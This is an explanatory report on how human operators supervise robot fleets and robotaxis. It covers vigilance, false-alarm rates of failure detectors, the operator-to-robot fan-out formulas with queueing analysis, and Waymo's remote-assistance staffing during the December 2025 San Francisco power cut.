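Reminding people to concentrate is less dependable. In one version of Mackworth's test, participants waited for a telephone call during the watch. Waiting made them perform worse overall, but they improved sharply when the caller urged them to try harder. The improvement may have come from the interruption rather than the encouragement. Telling people to expect more skips while an aircraft was in a "danger zone" made no difference.

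Planted test events make targets less rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was placing short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, among longer periods of rare targets without feedback. False alarms also rose, as would be expected if people had become more willing to report targets but no better at seeing them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) calls the tendency to miss rare targets particularly stubborn.

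An employer could insert recorded faults into a robot operator's video and tell the operator afterwards which ones they caught. This feedback should make operators more willing to report faults, whereas feedback on an ordinary quiet shift would mostly reward them for doing nothing. The control station would have to block any command sent in response to a recording, or an operator might stop a robot that was working properly. It would also have to end the test immediately if a real fault occurred.

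The benefit of giving operators extra work is harder to judge. The MIT participants who did more work found targets sooner, but they chose the extra work themselves, so the more attentive people may have done more of it. Overload theories also predict that extra work will make the decline worse if the main task is already demanding. Useful work on the same display, such as checking a robot's next target, seems better than an unrelated puzzle.

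Regular alerts can bring a distracted operator back to the display. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012) had each participant supervise several simulated vehicles for four hours with alerts and four hours without. The alerts seemed to help people who were distracted for much of the session, but may not suit those who could stay focused. This is a reason to adjust alerts to each person instead of using one fixed schedule.

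After the crash, Uber installed cameras that tracked where the operator was looking. If the operator looked away from the road for several seconds, the system alerted them immediately and sent a report to a supervisor. The system would very likely have exposed the phone use in Tempe, but it can't detect an operator who is looking at the road while thinking about something else, or one who misses an unexpected object in plain view.

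Uber also put a second operator back in each car. Wolfe's experiments with pairs of searchers give some reason to doubt that two people notice many more rare events than one. But the NTSB argued for a second operator partly because a colleague in the next seat reminds the first operator to do the job, an effect those experiments didn't test. A remote centre could get some of that benefit by seating operators together, but this could also distract them. The MIT participants sat together, and two of them spent half the session arguing about politics.

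## When should the system call for the operator's attention?

If operators can't stay alert through a long, quiet shift, a company can let them do other work until software calls them. This arrangement, called management by exception, works well when the alerts are nearly always right. But when faults are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Experiments with simulated drones show that busy people respond slowly to such alerts and miss some real faults.

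### Constant watching or waiting for a call

An operator who watches constantly can notice faults that no designer foresaw, such as smoke behind a shop robot, but only if they appear on the feed being watched. The operator will probably notice less as the watch goes on. An operator who waits for alerts can look anywhere, but learns only about faults that the system can detect. In the Tempe crash, the software's only alert came too late to help an operator who was relying on it.

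Software is better than people at detecting a dead motor or a lost connection, because it can identify the fault from a single reading at any hour. Faults that depend on context, such as a robot parked in front of a fire exit, are easier for people to notice. Brief faults are a particular problem for management by exception, because a can the robot dropped may have rolled out of view before the operator looks. Replaying the seconds before each alert would help.

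Operators can also respond to alerts and check each robot in turn between alerts. At five seconds per robot, checking 50 robots takes just over four minutes. These checks would catch a stalled robot that the software had missed, but usually not a hazard that develops within seconds.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose that one robot-minute in 500 contains a fault. This is close to the rate at which operators step in at the Tokyo shops. A detector catches 95 percent of the faults and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of normal minutes. Bayes' rule gives the share of its alerts that are right:

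share right = (0.002 × 0.95) ÷ (0.002 × 0.95 + 0.998 × 0.02) = 0.0019 ÷ 0.0219 ≈ 0.09

The detector classifies 98 percent of minutes correctly, but only about 9 percent of its alerts are real. Over an eight-hour shift with 50 robots, the operator would get about 46 real alerts and 479 false ones, or one alert every 55 seconds. Dismissing the false alerts at ten seconds each would take 80 minutes of the shift.

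### Moving the threshold

A designer can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before an alert. The table shows the effect on one shift with 24,000 robot-minutes and 48 faults, assuming the detector's threshold changes but its sensitivity stays the same (a d′ of about 3.7).

| False alarms per normal minute | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms in the shift | Alerts that are right |
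|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47 | 1 | 1,198 | 4% |
| 2% | 46 | 2 | 479 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 42 | 6 | 120 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 35 | 13 | 24 | 59% |
| 0.01% | 24 | 24 | 2 | 91% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2 to 0.1 percent removes 455 false alarms but makes the system miss 11 more faults. That may be acceptable for a shop robot that drops cans, but not for a car that might hit someone.

Two levels of alert would avoid some of this trade-off. The system could interrupt the operator at the 0.1 percent threshold and place a silent mark on the screen at the 2 percent threshold. The marks would cover the 11 extra faults, but only about 2 percent of the marks would indicate real faults, so operators would have good reason to ignore them.

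Alerting the operator only after the detector flags a problem in two consecutive minutes can help more. If the detector's errors in those minutes were independent, the system would still catch 90 percent of lasting faults, and about 82 percent of its alerts would be correct. Real errors are rarely independent, since a shadow that causes one false detection will probably cause another. The delay also makes this method unsuitable for urgent faults.

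### Imperfect alerts in drone experiments

The table also assumes that operators answer every alert. Whether they do depends on what Meyer (2001) called compliance, which is responding when an alert sounds, and reliance, which is trusting that all is well when none does. False alarms should weaken compliance, and missed faults should weaken reliance.

In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) ran two experiments on how unreliable alerts affect operators. Participants navigated a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems for failures. When the alerts were unreliable, false alarms were associated with worse handling of system failures, and misses with worse performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that the two effects were relatively independent.

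*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) repeated part of this work while tracking student pilots' eyes. The 39 pilots were split into four groups, and each pilot met ten 30-second system failures. One group had no alert and another had a perfect one. The third group's alert raised three false alarms and missed one failure, while the fourth group's raised one false alarm and missed three failures. The researchers called both flawed alerts 60 percent reliable.

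| Alert (Wickens and colleagues) | Failures detected when busy | Response time when busy | Looking time on the gauges | Ground targets found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 s | 13.0% | 89% |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 s | 5.7% | 82% |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s | 11.3% | 75% |
| Mostly misses | 58% | 14.8 s | 18.6% | 61% |

When pilots were busy inspecting a target, both flawed alerts were worse than no alert. Pilots whose alert often raised false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after it sounded, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots with a perfect alert. They then seem to have spent about seven more seconds checking that the failure was real. Pilots whose alert often missed failures looked at the gauges promptly when it sounded, but they also kept checking while it was silent and spent more time on the gauges than pilots with no alert.

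In quiet periods, every pilot detected every failure, and even the flawed alerts cut response times from about 7 seconds to 3. Poor alerts therefore did the most harm in busy periods, when pilots most needed help.

The main analysis seems to have had only seven or eight pilots per group, judging from the reported statistics. The difference in response time between the two flawed alerts is convincing (p < 0.01). The evidence for a difference in detection is weaker, because the reported p-value of 0.04 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The differences in the number of ground targets found were only marginally significant.

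A further experiment contradicted the original claim that the two effects are independent. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Half of the 80 test trials contained a fault. One group's alert sounded for all 40 faults but also in 32 of the 40 normal trials. Another group's alert sounded for only 8 faults and never in a normal trial.

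False alarms reduced compliance, as expected. People whose alert gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, compared with 0.41 seconds for people with a perfect alert, a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations. They still answered 93 percent of true alerts, so the main effect on compliance was delay. But false alarms also reduced reliance. Even before any alert had sounded, this group steered worse than the group with a perfect alert, by about 1.9 standard deviations. With only eight people per group, these effect sizes are probably too high.

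The false alarms also left people less able to tell faults from normal running. Their sensitivity (d′) was 2.04, compared with 3.03 for the group with no alert. The group whose alert missed most faults scored 2.61, which was not significantly lower than with no alert. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more damage because people notice them immediately, whereas a miss may pass unnoticed. They cite two other drone studies from 2005, one of them with several drones, in which false alarms also harmed other tasks.

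Much of this evidence comes from one research group at the University of Illinois, so independent replication would be valuable. The finding that frequent false alarms slow people down is still plausible, because it makes sense to check a doubtful alert.

Wickens and colleagues cite about 70 percent reliability as the point below which an alert stops being useful. Designers can't apply that figure directly to rare faults. The shop detector in the earlier example is right in 98 percent of minutes, but only 9 percent of its alerts are real. In the drone experiment, pilots were slow to respond even though nine of the 12 warnings were real.

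### How robots detect their own failures

Many new robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes between reactive and proactive failure detectors for these robots. A reactive detector examines camera images after the robot has moved, so it can catch a mistake only once it is visible. A proactive detector uses the model's internal values or planned movements before the robot acts on them. Signs of trouble include successive plans that contradict each other, movements that shrink to almost nothing, and large movements that achieve nothing.

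A proactive detector combines such signs into a failure score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Designers often set the threshold using scores from successful runs. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a detector that raises an alarm if either the plans become inconsistent or the model's internal values look unusual. This catches more failures than using either sign alone, but it also produces the false alarms from both.

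The failure detector's accuracy varies a lot with the robot's model. Ma and colleagues measured how often the detector gives a failing moment a higher score than a normal one, which guessing would do 50 percent of the time. On simulated tasks not seen in training, the rate for one version of the detector was 90.5 percent with one robot model, 85.8 percent with another, and 63.0 percent with a third. At that version's best threshold, the average alarm came slightly before the average failure began, though some individual alarms could have been late.

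*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, which counted an alarm as a success only if it came no later than the failure. The score was the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. On a real robot, the paper's detector scored 47.6 percent on familiar tasks but 25.8 percent on new ones. Random alarms would score at most 20 percent. The detector adds only 0.12 milliseconds to each step, so computing speed is not the obstacle.

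Podolinsky and colleagues also calculated that at least 58 to 71 percent of alerts should be right, depending on the false-alarm limit. These figures depend on failures being common, as their formula implies that at least 12 percent of attempts failed. If only one attempt in 500 failed and 10 percent of successful attempts triggered false alarms, the lowest limit they tested, at most 2 percent of alerts would be right.

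The best recent results come from a detector trained for particular jobs. In *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), software from Siemens watched two-armed robots through cameras and triggered an automatic recovery when it recognised a failure. It caught 15 of 18 failures when a real robot packed reels and 11 of 12 when a simulated robot sorted tools, taking about 0.2 seconds per judgement. It triggered no false recoveries in 80 trials, which is encouraging, but the true rate could still be almost 4 percent of trials. At that rate, most alarms would be false if only one trial in 500 failed.

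General-purpose AI models can judge a wider range of tasks, but less accurately. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 models could tell from recordings if each of 2,197 completed robot attempts had succeeded. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, compared with 0.50 for guessing. That model dates from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Most models built specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general ones, which suggests that they had learned the peculiarities of their training data.

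Detectors that rely on large models can also be slow. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues, 2025) tested a patrol robot that looked for hazards such as spills and blocked paths. The robot was correct in 114 of 125 trials, but its alerts took between 2.5 and 25.2 seconds. The hazards were large printed pictures that filled much of the camera's view, so real ones would probably be harder to recognise.

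### What detectors leave to people

Contact remains difficult for video-based detectors. In *FailBench*, no model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on close contact, such as checking whether a part is fully in place. The models also tended to label ambiguous footage as a success. Cropping the video to the important area improved the best model's overall score by 2.3 percentage points but barely changed the assembly results.

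When a robot struggles to judge contact from video, passing the case to a remote operator may not help much, because people struggle with this too. Another sensor might be more useful. Inceoglu, Aksoy and Sariel (2023), in *Multimodal Detection and Identification of Robot Manipulation Failures*, added a microphone to a robot that already had colour and depth cameras. Its failure-detection score (F1, which balances missed failures against false alarms) rose from 0.77 to 0.87. However, the reported figures are consistent with a test set of only 37 recordings, in which case adding sound produced just four more correct answers.

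A system can also miss an action that looks right but happens at the wrong time. *TIMID* (Gallego, Salanova and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for mistakes such as a robot visiting a toy lion before a ball when it should have visited the ball first. Each movement looks normal, so the detector has to follow the sequence. It also needs a written description of the mistake, so someone has to foresee it. A human supervisor who knows the purpose of the task could notice a mistake that nobody had described.

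New conditions are a problem for nearly all detectors, whose accuracy can fall when the lighting changes, the scene becomes cluttered or someone rewords an instruction. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses this by training and calibrating detectors on deliberately altered situations. Podolinsky and colleagues use a method that sets no threshold if it can't meet the requested limits on misses and false alarms. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated test runs, depending on the limits. An employer can use this result to identify jobs that still need someone watching. The safeguard is partial, because on new tasks the false-alarm limit held in only 40 to 86 percent of the runs where the method did set a threshold.

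### Should the person or the robot start the intervention?

People can catch errors that the robot doesn't detect, but only if they are watching. They also step in when they don't need to, and in the *Q-OIL* experiment their corrections were often no better than the robot's own action. A robot that asks for help can get the attention of someone who is busy elsewhere, but it won't ask about an error it hasn't detected.

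A robot can also pause before it asks for help, which gives the operator time to understand the situation. In demonstrations by Podolinsky and colleagues, a robot paused when its failure score crossed the threshold, received a correction from another AI model and then resumed. The demonstrations therefore don't show how a human would have performed. The detector also predicted the type of failure, which a company could use to choose between a retry, a stop and a call to an operator. Pausing is a poor choice when it isn't safe for the robot to stand still, as with a car on a railway crossing.

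Most recoverable failures may never need to reach an operator. Ajith and colleagues report that the robot in the reel-packing trials detected and fixed 13 of 18 failures by itself, missed three, and failed to fix two. It could have asked for help with the two it failed to fix, but a person would have had to notice the three it missed. Ajith and colleagues propose adding a measure of uncertainty so that the system can decide when to involve an operator.

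Some evidence from robot learning supports letting software choose when to use human effort. Marking exactly when each run starts to fail takes a lot of human time, so Ma and colleagues asked for labels only on the runs where their detector was least certain. On new tasks, the detector's score for recognising failing moments was 90.5 percent with these labels and 78.3 percent with the same number of randomly chosen ones. The gain was similar with a second robot model, but there was none with a third. People labelled the runs afterwards, without time pressure, and the method can miss errors that the detector misjudges with high certainty.

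None of these studies compared how the same operators performed when they chose when to intervene and when they waited for the robot to ask. Until one does, the safest arrangement is to have the robot ask for help but let the operator step in at any time.

### Showing a robot's confidence and plans

A control station could show a detector's score all the time instead of waiting for it to cross a threshold. But Podolinsky and colleagues note that a failure score need not be a probability. Operators could easily misread a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the robot will fail. A more useful display would show how often similar alerts have been real, such as "about 1 in 11" for the shop detector.

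Displays can make people feel safer without making them better supervisors. In a survey of 30 users of the patrol robot, Sotomi and colleagues found that 73 percent felt safer with its hazard detection and 67 percent had more confidence in its safety. They did not test whether users noticed when the detector was wrong, so the results don't show whether users trusted it too much.

Written explanations carry a similar risk. The models in *FailBench* tended to produce longer reasoning when their answers were wrong, so an operator who takes a long explanation as a sign of careful checking would trust some wrong answers more than correct ones.

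Telling operators what a detector tends to miss may work better. Dixon and colleagues told participants whether their alert was prone to misses or false alarms. Those who expected misses wrongly accepted the alert's silence in only 5 percent of the trials where it missed a fault, although watching the gauge made their steering worse. No group had to discover the alert's weakness alone, so the warning may not explain the low rate. Still, a note such as "does not check whether parts are fully inserted" would show operators where to look.

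The *Mirror Eyes* experiment suggested that showing what a robot plans to do next could help operators notice mistakes it makes without faltering, such as picking up the wrong object. A remote display could outline the next target on the live video, which would be less risky than a text label. If the software mistook a thermos for the bottle it was meant to collect, the label would read "bottle" as expected, but with an outline, the operator could see that the target was a thermos.

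## How many robots can one person supervise?

An operator who only answers alerts can cover more robots than one who watches video all day, as long as the robots don't all need help at once. The limit depends on how often robots need help, how long the help takes, and how long a robot can safely wait.

### The basic formula

The standard estimate of fan-out uses two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then takes to put it right. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, credit the formula to Olsen and Wood:

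fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1

If a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. The operator spends a minute on each of ten robots and gets back to the first just as it needs help again.

The formula gives a much higher number for the Tokyo shop robots. Fifty robots need about 50 interventions in an eight-hour shift, so each needs help about once every 480 minutes. If every intervention took the full five minutes, the fan-out would be 96, nearly twice the 50 robots that one operator watches.

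Robots that need more guidance have a lower fan-out. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. These figures correspond to operators spending about 43 and 60 percent of their time on the robot.

*FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality map table for supervising drones, used a version of the formula to choose fleet sizes for an experiment. In pilot studies, replanning a route took about 51 seconds, taking manual control took 38, and relaunching a recharged drone took 5. Each drone needed one of these about every 263 seconds. Those figures imply a fan-out of 9 to 12, depending on the mix of the two longer jobs.

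### Adding the time robots spend waiting

Nehme and Cummings point out that the basic formula assumes a perfect operator, who answers every request instantly, is never idle while a robot needs help, and always attends to the right robot. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time (WT):

fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

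A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has lost situation awareness and doesn't realise that the robot needs help. If each robot in the first example waits 30 seconds in a queue, the fan-out falls from 10 to 9 ÷ 1.5 + 1 = 7. If the operator also takes 30 seconds to notice the problem, it falls to 9 ÷ 2 + 1 = 5.5, or five robots in practice.

Cummings and Mitchell applied the revised formula to an experiment in which people supervised simulated drones attacking targets against a deadline. Counting the waits cut the estimated fan-out by up to 67 percent, and slow noticing was the largest cause. The estimate fell by 36 percent even under management by exception, which should nearly eliminate queues. These are recalculated limits. Every participant supervised four drones, so the experiment didn't test whether people failed with more.

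Switching between robots also takes time, because the operator has to remember what the next one was doing. If that takes 15 seconds, a one-minute job takes 75 seconds and the fan-out falls from 10 to 8.2. Nehme and Cummings add that the delay depends on which vehicles and tasks the operator switches between. An operator who drops a routine job for an urgent one will probably face this delay twice, once on leaving and again on returning.

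Group commands can raise fan-out by spreading one interaction over several robots, as *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains. If a one-minute command directs three robots, the operator spends an average of 20 seconds on each, and the basic formula gives a fan-out of 28. But a mistaken command would also reach all three. Group commands help little when each robot has a different problem.

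### Why averages mislead

If ten robots each need help a tenth of the time, on average one will need help at any moment. But if their problems occur at random, none will need help 35 percent of the time, and two or more will need it 26 percent of the time. The operator can't use the idle time to deal with problems that haven't occurred yet.

The table shows how this affects waiting in a simple queueing model. Robots still work alone for an average of nine minutes and then need an average of one minute of help, but both times vary randomly. The model assumes that the operator notices every request immediately and loses no time switching between robots.

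| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait before help | Robots working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 31 seconds | 4.3 |
| 7 | 64% | 58 seconds | 5.7 |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes | 7.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 5 minutes 18 seconds | 8.8 |

When one operator supervises ten robots, the supposed fan-out (the number one person can handle), a robot waits on average twice as long for help as the help takes. Going from ten robots to 15 adds an average of only 1.3 working robots, because one operator can keep at most nine running on average.

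Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In this queue, eight robots would keep the operator busy 71 percent of the time, so seven is a more sensible limit than ten. Even seven may be too many. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that vehicles waited longer when operators were busier, and that including this relationship made their simulation more accurate.

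An operator with a low average workload has more spare time to cope when several robots happen to need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help a robot arm needed while learning four tasks, then estimated that one operator supervising ten such robots would be busy from 8.5 percent of the time (for a task with a disk) to 30.8 percent (for one with a test tube). The paper warns that these averages set no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. It proposes staggering the robots' work and pausing only the one that needs help, but does not test this with a fleet.

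A robot arm can usually pause safely, and a shop robot that has dropped a can may be able to wait five minutes for help, but a car in the middle of an intersection can't wait that long. A company that wants to keep waits short will therefore often have idle operators.

### What happens when experimenters add robots

In Olsen and Wood's simulated search task, adding robots beyond about eight brought diminishing returns, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). Cummings and Mitchell report that people in other simulations controlled from one to 12 drones, or one to eight ground robots, depending on how much the vehicles did by themselves. These ranges are too wide for an employer to use in deciding how many robots to assign to one person, because they combine tasks with very different neglect and interaction times.

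In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), a person guided robots that were moving objects in cluttered scenes, either one robot at a time (40 runs) or four at once (10 runs). With a limit of 300 seconds per scene, 20 scenes could take up to 100 minutes of the operator's time one by one, or up to 25 minutes in groups of four. With four robots, planning took slightly longer and the success rate was lower. The system spent an average of 15 seconds waiting for the person.

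In *From One to Many* (2024), people working with a robot swarm rated the task as more difficult when more of the robots were active, particularly in longer sessions. Their emotional arousal rose as well.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether operators miss more faults as a fleet grows. The four-drone sound experiment doesn't settle the question, because participants had the same number of problems to solve with four drones as with one. In Parasuraman and colleagues' drone and ground-robot missions, people noticed fewer map changes when they had more targets to identify. This is indirect evidence that detection would fall with a larger fleet, which could also add work, but the number of robots didn't change in that comparison. A good test would let the number of faults rise with the number of robots, and record misses and false alarms as well as response times.

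### Waymo's 43 cars per assistant

In February 2026, Waymo disclosed that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey gives the same staffing but puts the fleet at "over 3,000", so the true ratio may be slightly higher. Waymo treats the operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential in the letter, even though the letter includes both figures needed to estimate it.

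The fleet has since grown to about 4,000 cars, according to Stumpf's October 2026 article *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, which cites reporting by Semafor. If Waymo still had 70 assistants, there would be about 57 cars per assistant, but it may have hired more. Keeping the February ratio with 20,000 cars would take about 467 assistants.

Waymo's letter says that its assistants don't continuously monitor any vehicle. When a car sends a request, the system assigns it to an available assistant. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the assistant then returns to the pool. Cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before an assistant answers.

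The ratio also hides differences among the cars and the staff. Some of the 3,000 cars are presumably parked or charging. Some of the 70 assistants belong to a team that handles collisions and talks to police, and each assistant can take only the types of request they are certified for. Far fewer than 70 people may therefore be available to answer a request about a blocked lane.

Trips are a better guide to the load. Waymo provides 400,000 trips a week, which is about 2,400 an hour, or 34 an hour for each assistant. All seven companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often a trip needs help, so any calculation of the load has to use an assumed rate.

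If each trip produced one request that took 30 seconds to answer, about 20 of the 70 assistants would be busy on average. If each assistant had a fixed group of 43 cars, 28 percent of requests would arrive while that assistant was busy, and the average wait would be about 12 seconds. With a shared pool, at least one assistant would almost always be free, even if demand doubled. On these assumptions, assistants could comfortably handle 43 cars each on an ordinary day.

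The shared pool works because requests from different cars are mostly independent, so only a few cars usually need help at the same time. In a citywide failure, many cars can need help at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

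A later filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission gives the timing. Signals began to fail around noon, and the cars handled the outages for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and assistants took longer to answer. Some cars stood at intersections while waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo notes that traffic and other drivers, rather than dark signals, caused some of these stops. After more than 96 percent of the 1,593 stops, the car continued by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but that seems to be the number of stops, not cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times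 and that one ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes.

Such a backlog could form in the same queue model. At 30 seconds per request, 70 assistants can answer 140 requests a minute. Ordinary trips use 40 of those, leaving 100. Suppose 600 cars are in the dark area, and each reaches a dark signal after two minutes of driving and always asks for confirmation. If no car had to wait for an assistant, each would send a request every two and a half minutes, for a total of 240 a minute.

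The queue can't grow forever, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. With 100 answers a minute for 600 cars, each car gets one every six minutes:

6 minutes = 2 minutes driving + 0.5 minutes being answered + 3.5 minutes waiting

At any moment, about 400 cars would be stopped at intersections, 350 of them still waiting for an assistant. If assistants took requests in order of arrival, cars in other cities would wait three and a half minutes too.

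The company would need to double its assistants, to over 140, to bring the wait down to a few seconds. The wait would fall about as much if cars asked for help at only one dark signal in three. The fixes described in Waymo's filing mostly take this second approach. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars more context and reduces their requests. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals also triggers an internal alert. With fewer requests, cars will cross more dark intersections without a human check, so the software has to be good enough to handle them alone.

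The real backlog is harder to explain than the one in the model. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, they would have taken about 58 hours of assistants' time, less than 70 assistants provide in an hour. If Waymo had similar staffing in December, it had enough assistant time for the day's total demand. The requests may have bunched together or taken much longer than 30 seconds to answer in gridlocked streets, or too few assistants may have been certified to answer them. Connection failures are another possible cause, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks.

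The cars usually resolve ordinary requests themselves before a person replies, which keeps the queue short. At some dark traffic signals, however, they waited for the reply, so slow replies left them stationary. Aurora (2026), a driverless-truck company, says its trucks would instead make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answered.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service, which supports his view. Waymo told a city hearing that it had let trips in progress continue so that riders would reach their destinations. Zoox has a rule that would take effect sooner. It told Senator Markey in a letter that it tracks how busy its assistants are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary.

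City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reports. An emergency that causes cars to request help also causes people to call about the cars, so moving staff between the two queues may shorten one wait but lengthen the other.

### Showing many robots on one screen

The display affects how quickly an operator finds the robot that needs help. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* cites work by Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman in which interface design had a large effect on how many robots people could control. There is less direct evidence on which layout is best, so the choice depends mainly on what each layout shows and how people look at screens.

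Tiled video shows every camera feed at once and can reveal faults that no software recognises. But a can that is 24 pixels wide on a full screen shrinks to 3 pixels when eight feeds share the width. Operators also tend to look at robots that are doing something purposeful, as in the two-robot gaze study, while a stalled robot's tile shows what looks like a still image. Tiles probably suit four or six robots much better than 50.

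A map shows where robots are in relation to one another. That would have been useful in San Francisco, where Stanford CIS observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have had to free particular cars first, and an assistant who sees one car at a time could tell it to proceed into a space that another stalled car is blocking. A map can also reveal a robot that is driving smoothly down the wrong tunnel. But it doesn't show what is in front of the robot, and people often miss an icon that moves while they are busy elsewhere.

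Status icons take up the least space. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, each drone on the map changed colour with its action, such as arming or returning to base, and a separate window gave its details. An operator can scan 50 icons in a few seconds, but an icon shows only what the software has detected, so it would still be green if a robot picked up the wrong cup and the software missed the mistake.

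Sorting requests by urgency saves the operator from searching, and it also changes how long robots wait. If a five-minute job and a ten-second job arrive together, doing the short one first delays the long one by only ten seconds, while the reverse order makes the short one wait five minutes. A car blocking an ambulance should go ahead of both. According to the SFCTA, Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that it had created a triage system of this kind. Sorting by urgency alone could leave minor problems waiting indefinitely, so a request should move up as it ages.

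When 300 cars send the same request, sorting doesn't help much, so the display should combine the requests into one item, such as "dark signals, 300 cars", and let a senior operator change the rule for the whole area.

For a large fleet, the best arrangement is probably a list of robots ranked by urgency beside a map, with live video and a short replay for the selected robot. A robot that fails without sending a help request stays at the bottom of the list, where the operator may miss it. A spare video window could cycle through the robots that haven't sent one.

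## What do robotaxi remote assistants notice and miss?

Robotaxi assistants usually see a street only after a car sends them a question about it, and they typically answer within seconds. They don't have to monitor uneventful driving for long periods, but they can't catch a hazard that the car hasn't flagged. None of the seven companies that wrote to Senator Markey disclosed how often its assistants answer wrongly. In the best-documented mistake, an assistant answered "No" to a question about a school bus in Austin, Texas.

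### What assistants may do

According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, its assistants do jobs ranging from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car sends a request when a scene is ambiguous, sometimes even if it could confidently proceed. It can reject or delay a suggested path. In one example, a car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the route. Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road by prompting it to go forward at 2 miles per hour with the steering fixed. The company says nobody has used the tool outside training.

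Tesla allows its assistants to do more. They can change a car's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it. They can take control only at 2 miles per hour or less, and the software then caps the speed at 10 miles per hour. An assistant answering a question about a bus can concentrate on the bus, but one who is driving must also watch for hazards such as a child stepping out from behind it.

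Assistants at different companies also receive different cues. Zoox gives its assistants what the car's sensors detect, including sound, and the car's next planned action. Motional gives its assistants data from the outside cameras and sensors but no sound from the cabin. Tesla's assistants can talk with riders.

The table combines the companies' letters with latency figures that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected. Shift lengths include breaks.

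| Company | What assistants can do | One-way latency | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Not given | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100–140 ms, 500 at worst | About 8 hours |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Nuro | Give limited input in unusual situations | 200 ms | Not given |
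| Tesla | Advise, change the path, drive as a last resort | Not given | About 8.5 hours |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | About 9 hours |
| Zoox | Assess a scene, suggest a path | 333 ms at worst | Not given |

May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, which fits the laboratory evidence on vigilance better than Aurora's 12-hour shifts do. But assistants who answer separate requests aren't keeping a continuous watch, so that evidence may not apply to them. Fatigue could still slow them or make them careless late in a shift.

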